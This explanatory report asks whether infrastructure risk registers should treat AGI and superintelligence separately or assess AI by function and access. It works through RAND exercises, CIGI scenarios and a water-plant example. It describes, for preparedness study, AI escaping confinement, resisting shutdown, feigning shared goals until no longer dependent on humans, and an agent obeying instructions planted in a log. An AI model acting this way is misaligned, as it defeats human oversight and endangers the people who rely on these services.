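# Should AGI and superintelligence be separate risk categories for critical infrastructure?

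## How infrastructure risk is assessed, and what narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence mean

Critical infrastructure consists of systems and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety, such as the power grid, water treatment, hospitals, payment networks and railways. The companies and public bodies that run these services assess what could go wrong with them, as do the government agencies that oversee them, and in the past few years they have had to include artificial intelligence (AI) in their assessments. Much of the AI used in infrastructure is narrow, meaning that it does one job, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Developers are also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed the best people at nearly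 all of them. Analysts disagree about whether infrastructure assessments should treat AGI and superintelligence as separate risk categories or put every AI system through the same tests, however general it is.

### What counts as critical infrastructure, and who assesses it

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, public health or safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, health care and public health, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water and wastewater. The list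 comes from Presidential Policy Directive 21, an Obama-era order, according to *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. President Biden replaced that directive in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). He kept the same 16 sectors, although in 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had raised space and the bioeconomy as possible additions.

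AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own, according to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Creating an AI sector would be a different reform from adding a risk category for AGI. The sector would cover data centres and models as assets to protect, while the risk category would cover AGI as a possible threat to existing sectors.

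The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, piece of equipment, network or system, or a part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. It covers eleven sectors, from energy and banking to drinking water and space. The United States has a similar concept, the National Critical Functions. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes these as functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. The inclusion of "corruption" matters for AI because an assessor who counted only destroyed assets would miss a utility's forecasting model that had started to give wrong answers.

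Operators, the bodies that run a service, assess the risks to their own facilities. A power company knows which controllers open which breakers and which controllers a remote engineer can reach, but it knows little about systems beyond its own network. Sector agencies assess risk across a whole sector. In the United States, these are called sector risk management agencies, and they include the Department of Energy for energy, the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is responsible for eight sectors, including dams, communications and nuclear, and for the elections subsector, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*.

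National governments have to deal with failures that cross sector lines, such as a blackout that stops both water pumps and card payments. NSM-22 assigned the cross-sector risk assessment to a National Coordinator, who was to write it with the sector agencies. Each agency was also to write a risk assessment and a risk management plan for its own sector. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver’s Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* describes this division of labour and adds that the coordinator's work would inform a non-public list of "Systemically Important Entities". According to CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*, the cycle was to end with a 2025 national plan to replace the one from 2013.

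It is unclear how much of this system will survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the legal framework for confidential coordination between government and infrastructure owners. Press reports in early 2026 said a replacement was under consideration. JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* suggests that a 2025 executive order might also lead to a new national "risk register", with sectors added or removed. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, released in late November 2026, announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems.

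A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong, usually with a score and a responsible person for each. In a register, the debate about categories of AI becomes a practical decision about whether to add an entry.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security assessors usually break a risk into three parts. Threat is how likely an attack or hazard is over some period, typically a year. Vulnerability is how likely the attack is to succeed once it comes. Consequence is how much harm follows if it does succeed. An assessor who can put numbers on all three multiplies them:

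expected loss per year = threat × vulnerability × consequence

As an example with invented figures, a water utility might estimate a 10% chance each year of a serious attack on its treatment controls, a 20% chance that such an attack would succeed, and $500 million of harm if it did.

10% × 20% × $500 million = $10 million a year

The $10 million is a long-run average. The chance of a successful attack is 10% × 20%, or 2% a year, so on average the utility would lose $500 million in one year out of 50 and nothing in the other 49. The average is useful for comparison. If new safeguards halved the attacker's chance of success to 10%, the expected loss would fall to $5 million, so by this calculation the safeguards would be worth up to $5 million a year. Many assessors use ratings from one to five when they lack probabilities. The formula also has limits, since an attacker who sees that one target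 is better protected may pick another. Still, any new entry for AGI would have to fit into this calculation.

Risk depends mostly on how much harm an attack could cause and how probable it is, and both have been hard to measure for AI. An executive order of October 2023 required the sector agencies to assess the risks of AI to their sectors, with the first assessments due in January 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guidance from DHS did not have agencies fully measure either one. GAO also found that all of the first assessments fell short. These assessments covered AI of the kind available in 2023, not AGI.

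MITRE recommends deciding what level of consequence would be unacceptable before deciding whether to apply AI to a given function. This requires someone to work out the worst the function could do if it went wrong, but it doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks. A model that forecasts load on a power grid cannot read an X-ray, and retraining it to do so would amount to building a different model. General-purpose AI does many different tasks with a single model. The same chatbot can draft a letter, summarise a maintenance manual and write code for a controller. A general-purpose model does not necessarily match people at all of these tasks.

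AGI generally means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale in 2023 and placed that year's chatbots at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging". The same chatbot therefore counted as an early AGI on the DeepMind scale but fell far short of the charter's definition.

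The definition of superintelligence is similarly unclear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term familiar, counted a large collection of lesser minds working together as one possible form of it. By that definition, a data centre full of AGIs might qualify even if none of them were cleverer than a good engineer. The US executive branch has added to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" as its term for all artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026.

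How people define AGI can change what they advise, even when they agree on the technical facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran about a contest with China over AGI. Participants' recommendations to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal processes.

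Other writers don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. A July 2026 RAND paper on resilience, for example, groups both under "advanced AI". That may be good enough for a national strategy, but an assessor deciding whether to add one line or two to a risk register would have to distinguish them.

### Three ways AI enters an assessment

Where an AI system belongs in a risk assessment depends on who deployed it and who is directing it, and little on how general it is.

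AI can be a component that the operator runs. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* gives the examples of utilities forecasting demand with it, transport networks routing traffic and security teams detecting intrusions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that infrastructure operators have long used AI to make predictions and spot anomalies, and are now adding AI agents, which also take actions. An AI component can fail without being attacked, which makes it a hazard. Attackers can also break into it, which adds to vulnerability. The amount of harm depends heavily on whether the AI only advises a human or sends commands to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

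Human attackers can also use AI, even against an operator that has no AI of its own. *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2026), a one-page briefing from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns that AI lets criminals attack with more precision, and that control systems which used to be "air-gapped" (physically separate from outside networks) now have connections that attackers can use to reach them. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) proposes a procedure governments could use to decide how to respond as new AI capabilities for cyberattack appear. Its recommendations include more wargames, wider access to AI expertise inside government, more resilient infrastructure and careful use of AI in defence.

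The formula can account for this case with new numbers in the existing register entry. In the water utility's illustrative entry, suppose that AI tools bring in more attackers, raising the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 15%, and also raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%. Expected loss then rises from $10 million to $30 million a year.

An AI system can also act without authorisation, when no operator installed it for the purpose and no human attacker is directing it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists this as one of the five. An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as "an independent actor on the global stage", for example if a system with advanced programming skills broke out of its confinement and operated across cyberspace. In October 2025 RAND published the results of an exercise based on a version of this problem, the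 "Robot Insurgency" scenario. The AI in the scenario controls robots and drones and, according to a note in the RAND text, the control systems for water and power. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants settled on three priorities for preparing for such a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

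An exercise of this sort assumes the event in order to study the response, so it isn't evidence of how likely the event is, but it does show what an assessor would lack. The same is true of RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), which calls on AI developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and on governments to coordinate better across sectors and borders.

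Real cases will sometimes fit more than one of these categories. An operator's own agent that goes beyond its permissions starts as a component and becomes an unauthorised actor, and a hacker who hijacks a utility's model turns a component into a tool. The official US list for infrastructure uses three different headings, according to *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats* (Paganini, 2024): attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. An attacker's tool fits under the first, and an operator's component fits under the other two. An AI system acting by itself fits none of them well. An assessor could file it as a design failure, but the design would be some distant developer's, and the affected utility might never have bought the product.

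In practice, the categories of AI get mixed up with the ways AI enters an assessment. Narrow AI routinely appears as a component and as a tool, while discussions of AI as an unauthorised actor are nearly always about AGI or something beyond it. The two sides disagree about whether that link is necessary or just a habit of the literature.

### The RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security

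The question took its present form in a 22-page report that RAND published in April 2024, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis: Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure*, by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy. The report belongs to a series on what emerging technologies mean for DHS missions. It was produced by the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND operates for DHS. The centre's mandate is to give independent and objective advice, according to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report*. Gerstein had previously been Acting Under Secretary for Science and Technology at DHS, according to RAND's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Supporting Federal Agencies* (2022).

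Gerstein and Leidy's brief was to develop a method for assessing emerging technologies and then to use it. The summary in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), from a standards organisation that counts RAND among its members, allows a fair reconstruction. They began with availability: which AI applications for critical infrastructure will exist over the next ten years? They then followed five factors that could speed up or hold back those applications:

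- the maturity of the science and technology
- use cases, demand and market forces
- resources
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory obstacles
- how accessible the technology is to those who might want it

The AI study then divided risks and scenarios into the usual categories of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and assessed them over the short, medium and long term. A companion RAND study on drone swarms defined these periods as the next three years, three to five years, and five to ten years, according to Counter-IED Report's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*. The AI study's ten-year horizon fits the same pattern.

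The scope covered two uses of AI, namely monitoring and controlling infrastructure, and helping adversaries to attack it. Those are the component and the tool. Unauthorised action by an AI system was not a use case, although the idea does seem to have come up. An account of the study on the technology blog prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* mentions warnings about AI systems whose values run against those of humanity, and the thought that such scenarios may become more likely as AI spreads through everyday life. (The post mixes in material of the blogger's own, including praise for some Russian chatbots, so it is a weak witness on details.)

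Gerstein and Leidy drew their evidence from writing about smart cities, which use sensors, networks and data analysis to run services such as traffic, energy and waste. This was a sensible place to find AI already used in infrastructure, but the literature covers components, mostly narrow AI, and provides little evidence about how an AGI would behave near a power grid.

To place AI "in its current state of maturity", NISO's study distinguishes artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence and artificial super intelligence. NISO expects that by 2034, the end of the study's ten-year period, the technology "will very likely still only have achieved ANI". It says progress depends on several other fields at once, including high-performance computing, advanced semiconductors, robotics, machine learning, language processing and the ability to gather and protect key data.

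The study separated AGI and superintelligence from other AI as stages of maturity, but it did not give each one its own threat, vulnerability and consequence. The separation also made little difference for the decade under review, because the forecast placed both stages after it. According to prog.world, the risks within that decade would build gradually as cities relied more on AI, malicious users grew in number, and their abilities grew with the technology.

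The ten-year judgement should carry less weight than "very likely" suggests, partly because the three categories leave out general-purpose AI. A model that writes code, translates and answers medical questions is hardly narrow, yet few people would have called the models of early 2024 AGI. Prog.world reports that AI had so far reached only the narrow stage, "although some claim that a few applications have demonstrated early AGI". If everything short of AGI counts as narrow, the forecast is only that AGI will not arrive by 2034. It could hold even if AI systems came to do far more tasks and were used far more widely, which would affect infrastructure operators.

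In its 2025 exercises and 2026 resilience paper, RAND treats AGI as something for governments to prepare for now. This work does not retract the 2024 forecast, since other RAND researchers wrote it and preparing for an event is compatible with thinking it unlikely. RAND also funded the robot insurgency work from its own income and donations, without a commission from DHS. Still, anyone who cites the 2024 forecast as a reason to leave AGI out of an assessment should know that RAND was running exercises on AGI emergencies eighteen months later.

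The water utility has three options for its register, which lists an attack on the treatment controls at $10 million a year. It could add a separate entry for AGI, and perhaps another for superintelligence, each with its own threat, vulnerability, consequence and safeguards. It would then need numbers for an event with no past cases, and would have to avoid counting the same attack twice. It could instead keep the existing entry and raise its score as AI makes attacks more frequent or more successful, as in the increase from $10 million to $30 million. Or it could do neither, because it expects no AGI within its planning period, or because it already examines each AI system by what it does and what it can reach, and thinks the label would add nothing.

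## The case for assessing AGI and superintelligence separately

Of the water utility's three options, a separate entry for AGI or superintelligence would take the most work. The people with the best reasons for one mostly write about national security, and they want governments to start planning for such systems now. They seldom mention risk registers, but what they write about the danger suggests five arguments for a separate infrastructure category. An AGI or superintelligence could have aims that no human attacker has. It could hit many sectors at once. It could defeat the recovery plans that assessments rely on. No single operator could manage the risk. Finally, if all AI shares one entry, frequent small failures will draw attention away from the rare extreme one.

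### Why plan for a system that does not exist

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss how AI might affect national security by 2030. They were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the meeting and the scenarios they wrote for it.

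They built the scenarios from three unknowns: how fast AI capabilities will grow (five possible paths, from a stall to superintelligence), whether people will be able to control the systems, and whether many developers, two or only one will be at the front. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

- AI Stall: systems are barely more capable than in 2026, but more reliable and in much wider use.
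- Precarious Precipice: systems fall short of AGI but do a great deal of human work, and hasty adoption in critical infrastructure has caused local catastrophes.
- Hypercompetition: rival companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- Hyperpower: a single company or state controls the only one.
- Rogue ASI: one or more superintelligences exist and nobody controls them.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, but this isn't evidence of how likely it is, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios that they thought governments neglected. They included two in which people control a superintelligence, which they consider highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

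All five scenarios continue past AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to be a brief stage, since a developer with one human-level system could immediately run many copies of it at higher speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, also expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. If they're right, a risk register needs one new line rather than two, and AGI matters mainly as a sign that superintelligence is close.

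The advice that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence, which could arrive within five years, rests on two premises. The first is that there is credible evidence for this timeline, given the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the views of respected scientists. The second is that the effects could be so large that even a small chance justifies preparation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that ignoring the possibility would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5%.

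A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year if spread evenly. The water utility estimated a 2% annual chance of a successful attack, and that risk clearly belongs in the register. But the 5% is an example of a low probability, not a forecast. It is also only the chance that AGI or superintelligence will exist, so an assessor would still have to estimate how likely such a system is to harm a water supply. The reasoning justifies putting the subject on a government's agenda, but it doesn't provide the estimates needed for a register entry.

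### An attacker with aims of its own

The day before the Ottawa workshop, Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI presents five hard national security problems, which he and his colleague Joel Predd had set out in a paper that February. To show the scale of the change he had in mind, he asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand.

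| Problem | What could happen | Bearing on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One side suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Direct: skill at finding weaknesses in military networks would also help against power and water controls |
| Systemic shifts | The countries that adopt AGI best gain military and political power | Slight |
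| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches amateurs through making malware or other weapons | Direct: more people could attack a utility |
| Artificial entities | AGI acts outside human control and may resist being turned off | Direct: the attacker has no human behind it |
| Instability | The race for AGI raises tensions and could start a war | Indirect: infrastructure would be a target in the war |

Mitre of RAND didn't rate the problems by their relevance to infrastructure, so the right-hand column is an inference from his descriptions. In a later talk, he warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that rushed to build a cyber weapon before its rivals did could add to the instability.

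Wonder weapons and empowered nonexperts both involve human attackers, so the utility could account for them by raising the numbers in its existing entry, as it did when AI tools increased its expected loss from $10 million to $30 million a year. Artificial entities are harder to fit into that entry, and the argument about aims is based on them.

To estimate a threat, a security assessor asks who might attack and what they want. Criminals want money, while a hostile state wants leverage over its opponent, usually without provoking a war. An AGI might pursue goals that its developers never intended and don't know about. If so, the record of human attacks is a poor guide to whether it would attack, what it would target or what would make it stop, and an assessor would need to estimate the threat separately.

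An AGI with its own goals could search for weak points as a human attacker does, such as the one pump station with a default password, and might be as hard to deter as the weather. A government can threaten a human attacker or pay him off. Storms also lack human motives, and utilities have planned for them for a century. But storms don't search for weak points, and planners have long records of them, while there are no records of AGIs. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want officials to stop thinking of AI only as a tool that an enemy might use, since in the Rogue ASI scenario "the AI is the enemy".

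This is a good reason to distinguish AI that acts by itself from AI that a person directs. It's a weaker reason to distinguish AGI from less general AI, because a fairly limited system could also pursue a goal that nobody intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that sorts catastrophic risks separately by the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature) and by whether humans, the AI or both are acting. With such a scheme, the utility could open an entry for AI acting on its own without having to decide whether the system had reached AGI, a threshold that Mitre and Predd call "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*.

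### Many sectors at once

Most attackers specialise. A gang that knows how to get money out of a bank's payment system usually knows little about chlorine dosing at a water plant, and learning would take it months. An AGI would by definition be competent in both fields, and because it is software, it could work on both at once. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that a developer with one human-level system could almost immediately run many copies of it around the clock. Sector assessments mostly examine serious attacks one sector at a time. If all this is right, adding up those assessments will badly understate the chance of losing several sectors together, and that chance needs a separate assessment.

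Some invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose that water, power and payments each face a 2% chance of a successful attack every year. If the attacks have nothing to do with one another, the chance of all three in the same year is:

2% × 2% × 2% = 0.0008%

If three sectors each have a 2% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, all three would be lost in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If a single AI system instead accounts for the 2% in each sector, and it succeeds in all of them whenever it succeeds in one, the chance of losing all three is 2% a year, or once in 50 years. The three sector assessments would be the same in both cases.

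An AI attacker could make water and payment systems fail together by attacking each one separately, even if the two aren't connected. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because several systems fail from one shared cause. A blackout can also stop the water pumps, but it spreads along connections that engineers can map in advance.

The weak point is the assumption that success in one sector brings success in the others. Water plants and banks run different equipment behind different defences, so a system that is competent in both fields might still break into only one.

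### Recovery plans that no longer work

The utility's estimate of $500 million in harm depends on unstated assumptions about recovery. It might assume that engineers can restore the controllers from backups, run the pumps by hand in the meantime and borrow crews from the next county. An intelligent system trying to prolong the outage could corrupt the backups beforehand, and if it had also attacked the next county, that county would have no crews to lend. The existing entry's consequence estimate would be too low for such an attacker, and the assessor would have to make a new one.

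In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Rogue ASI scenario, the system pretends to share human goals until it no longer needs people's help, and by then it is probably too late to stop it. Participants in Ottawa expected events to move faster than officials could make decisions.

Even a successful defence against a rogue superintelligence could do enormous damage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that governments be ready to shut down the internet and large parts of the digital infrastructure, possibly for a long time, if a superintelligence escaped from its data centre. Workshop participants discussed using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. The consequences of a rogue superintelligence therefore include the damage done by stopping it, and power and water companies would suffer much of that damage even if the system never attacked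 them.

Separate assessment also helps show which precautions need their own entry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which guard against one in particular. Hardening digital systems against cyberattack is a no-regrets measure, and ordinary hackers are reason enough for a utility to do it. Stockpiles, paper-based contingency systems and off switches for a superintelligence are necessary bets that guard against the Rogue ASI scenario. A utility would find it hard to use its entry for ordinary cyberattacks to justify spending on preparations for months without the internet.

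Recovery can also get worse without AGI. Participants who discussed Precarious Precipice, a scenario in which AI stays short of AGI, worried that heavy automation would leave nobody who remembered how to do the work by hand. A utility whose staff had lost these skills would have a longer outage after any attack or flood.

### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises come closest to testing these arguments on the people who would have to respond. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

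In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

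The fifty participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Much of the discussion was about what to switch off, but Smith and colleagues don't mention anyone from the Department of Energy or DHS, or anyone who runs a power grid or a waterworks.

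Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought it would be very hard to do both. On this point the exercises support separate treatment, because a plan that assumed a human enemy could lead a government to respond wrongly. Participants also wanted to know more about the agents' motives and asked for rules of engagement for such an opponent.

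RAND's analysts drew the participants' three priorities for preparation from themes in the discussion notes, not from a vote.

Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly. That would include capturing a copy of the AI, tracing where it came from and telling an accident from a deliberate attack. Many pointed out that the people who could do this mostly work for AI companies.

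They also wanted more resilient infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, participants realised they could not rely on the telephone network to organise a response, because the agents would probably have compromised it.

The third priority was to write a detailed plan in advance for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the country could shut down the riskiest ones and leave the rest running. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect or unplug, they fell back on the official list of critical sectors, which covers most of the economy.

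If experienced officials can't say what to disconnect, that is worth knowing however likely a robot insurgency is. The designers assumed the crisis, so the exercises can't show how likely it is. The exercises also didn't test whether the three preparations would work. Smith and colleagues call their results an "initial view" and plan to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities supplied.

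The exercises are also weak evidence for a category defined by AGI. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control, and they write that such a crisis could come from "merely advanced AI". The agents in the scenario are dangerous because they are widespread, uncontrolled and connected to machines, and they could be all three without matching people at most cognitive tasks. Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, including better cyberdefence for critical infrastructure.

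### A risk with no owner

A water utility can use its risk register to make its head of operations responsible for the risk of an attack on the treatment controls. That person can change passwords, cut off remote access and train staff to run the plant by hand. If a superintelligence were loose on the internet, those measures would have no effect on the threat. The developer decides how to train and contain the system, and the owner of a data centre, perhaps in another country, can switch it off. If the people who could reduce the risk all work outside the utility, an assessment by the utility alone will achieve little, and a body with more power has to make one.

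Participants in RAND's exercises soon found that even the US government could not handle the crisis alone. It would need help from the companies that made the dangerous robots, some of them foreign, to shut them down, and information from the owners of the affected networks to find out what the AI was doing. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for a crisis of this kind. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that avoiding the worst outcomes will probably take cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. They want those governments to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the risk tolerable.

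The argument is convincing about who should assess the risk, but it is a reason not to give every operator an AGI entry. No utility can prevent a severe solar storm either, but utilities plan for the resulting blackout while governments assess the chance of a storm. Similarly, a national body would assess AGI and superintelligence and tell operators what sort of outage to prepare for. A utility could then plan for a long loss of power and communications without needing a view on superintelligence.

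### Everyday failures and the rare extreme

One argument for giving extreme events their own entry in a risk register is that a shared entry would crowd them out. Managers usually start with the highest-scoring entries. If all AI shares one entry, an assessor will tend to score it on the failures that have already happened, because those have records. The safeguards that follow will suit those failures and may do nothing about an extreme event that has never occurred.

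Suppose a national agency rates likelihood and harm from one to five and multiplies the two. Faulty AI forecasts turn up at some utility every month and waste a little money, so the agency scores them 5 × 2 = 10. An AI attack that brought down water, power and payments together would score 1 × 5 = 5, so the agency would deal with the forecasts first.

In dollars the order is reversed. Say that the faulty forecasts cost $1 million a year in total, and that the attack has a one-in-1,000 chance each year and would cost $50 billion:

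0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The attack's expected loss is now 50 times that of the forecasts. The five-point scale didn't show this because it has no score high enough for a $50 billion disaster.

Government planning shows signs of the same neglect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. The report describes policymakers' efforts as fragmented and "largely oriented toward today's systems". In February 2026 Cass-Beggs put AGI and superintelligence among the scenarios the world is least ready for, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Neither source shows that a shared AI entry causes the neglect. Officials might instead doubt that AGI is coming.

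The agency could also fix its register without mentioning AGI. It could score harm in dollars, though it would then need the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody can currently check. Or it could add an entry for any AI event that disables several sectors at once. That entry would cover the extreme event whether a superintelligence or thousands of ordinary agents caused it. It would also match the views participants gave the Federation of American Scientists. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious national security risks, but they expected the danger to grow gradually as systems became more autonomous and better at reasoning, rather than begin at a single milestone such as AGI.

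## The case for assessing AI by its function and access instead

Some analysts would assess every AI system, however general, by asking what it controls, what else it can reach, and how quickly people can step in when it goes wrong. A system's function is the job it does, such as setting the speed of a pump. Its access is everything it can read or change, including machines, networks and accounts. Supporters of this approach can accept that AGI is possible. They think that once an assessor knows a system's function and access, learning that it is also an AGI would change little.

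### Why the label might not matter

A chlorine pump delivers the same dose whether the command came from an engineer, a twenty-year-old program or a superintelligence. A crude system that can open the gates of a dam could drown a village, while a far more intelligent one that can only read last week's pressure data has few ways to hurt anyone, so ranking the two by intelligence would put them in the wrong order.

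Access is also easier to check than intelligence. A utility can look up which accounts have permission to change a controller's settings, but there is no agreed test for whether a vendor's model is an AGI. The utility can also often remove a dangerous permission the same day it finds it, even though it can't make the model less general.

The time people have to intervene varies between services. A water company with a full storage tank may have hours to correct a chemical dosing error, whereas a grid operator may have seconds before one failed line overloads the next. The same AI with similar permissions could be tolerable at a waterworks but reckless to use on the grid, and a single national score for AGI would hide that difference.

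### Two AI systems at one water plant

Suppose a water plant is choosing between two AI systems to set its chlorine dose. One is a narrow controller that reads the sensors and outputs a number. The other is a general-purpose agent that can also read maintenance logs and write reports. Both have write access to the dose setting and, officially, to nothing else.

The figures are invented. The normal dose is 2 milligrams per litre, the pump can deliver at most 10, and the plant's own limit for water leaving the storage tank is 4. The tank holds 8 million litres, and water flows through it at 2 million litres an hour.

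Say that the AI wrongly sets the dose to the maximum. A sensor raises an alarm, and a technician switches to manual dosing 15 minutes after the mistake. By then, 500,000 litres of overdosed water have replaced the same amount of normal water in the tank. Once it has all mixed, the average is:

(7.5 million × 2 + 0.5 million × 10) ÷ 8 million = 2.5 milligrams per litre

That is within the limit. If nobody steps in for two hours, the overdosed water replaces half the tank and the average rises to 6, which is too high. The difference comes from the technician's speed, the size of the tank and the strength of the pump. The calculation is the same for both AI systems, and so is the best safeguard: a pump that could deliver no more than 4 milligrams would keep the water within the limit however long the mistake lasted. (It wouldn't help if the AI set the dose to zero and let germs through, so the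 plant would need a minimum dose as well.)

The agent can go wrong in more ways, and its safeguards have to allow for that.

| | Narrow controller | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely causes of a bad dose | A faulty sensor, or river water unlike the training data | The same, plus invented readings and malicious instructions hidden in a log |
| Worst dose it can set | 10 milligrams per litre, or none | 10 milligrams per litre, or none |
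| Safeguards | Limits on the pump, a second sensor, an alarm | The same, plus human approval of changes and checks on the text it reads |
| Recovery | Dose by hand, then repair or replace the model | Dose by hand, then also check every account and file the agent could reach |

The comparison assumes that the two systems have the same access. If the agent's account can also change the alarm settings, or if technicians trust its reports more than the sensors, the agent could turn a 15-minute mistake into a two-hour one. The controller can't do this because it can only output a number.

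Supporters of the approach would answer that the assessor made a poor list. The agent could affect both the alarm and the technician's trust, so the assessor should have listed them as part of its access. That's a fair answer, but a complete list can be hard to write. A careful engineer could probably list everything a current product can affect at one plant. But if a system were much better than the engineer at finding software flaws or persuading people, the list might miss an important way it could affect the plant.

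### What US and allied agencies already advise

Official US guidance already classifies AI risks to infrastructure regardless of how general the AI is. DHS's April 2024 voluntary guidelines for infrastructure operators, *Mitigating AI Risk*, use three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. DHS wrote the guidelines with the Department of Commerce, the sector agencies and independent regulators, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

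If a controller at the water plant misjudges unusual river water, that is a failure, and if an agent there obeys instructions planted in a log, that is an attack targeting AI. Both incidents would fall into the same categories if an AGI were doing the job. DHS calls AI risks to infrastructure "highly contextual" and tells operators to account for their own circumstances, which is close to the function-and-access view.

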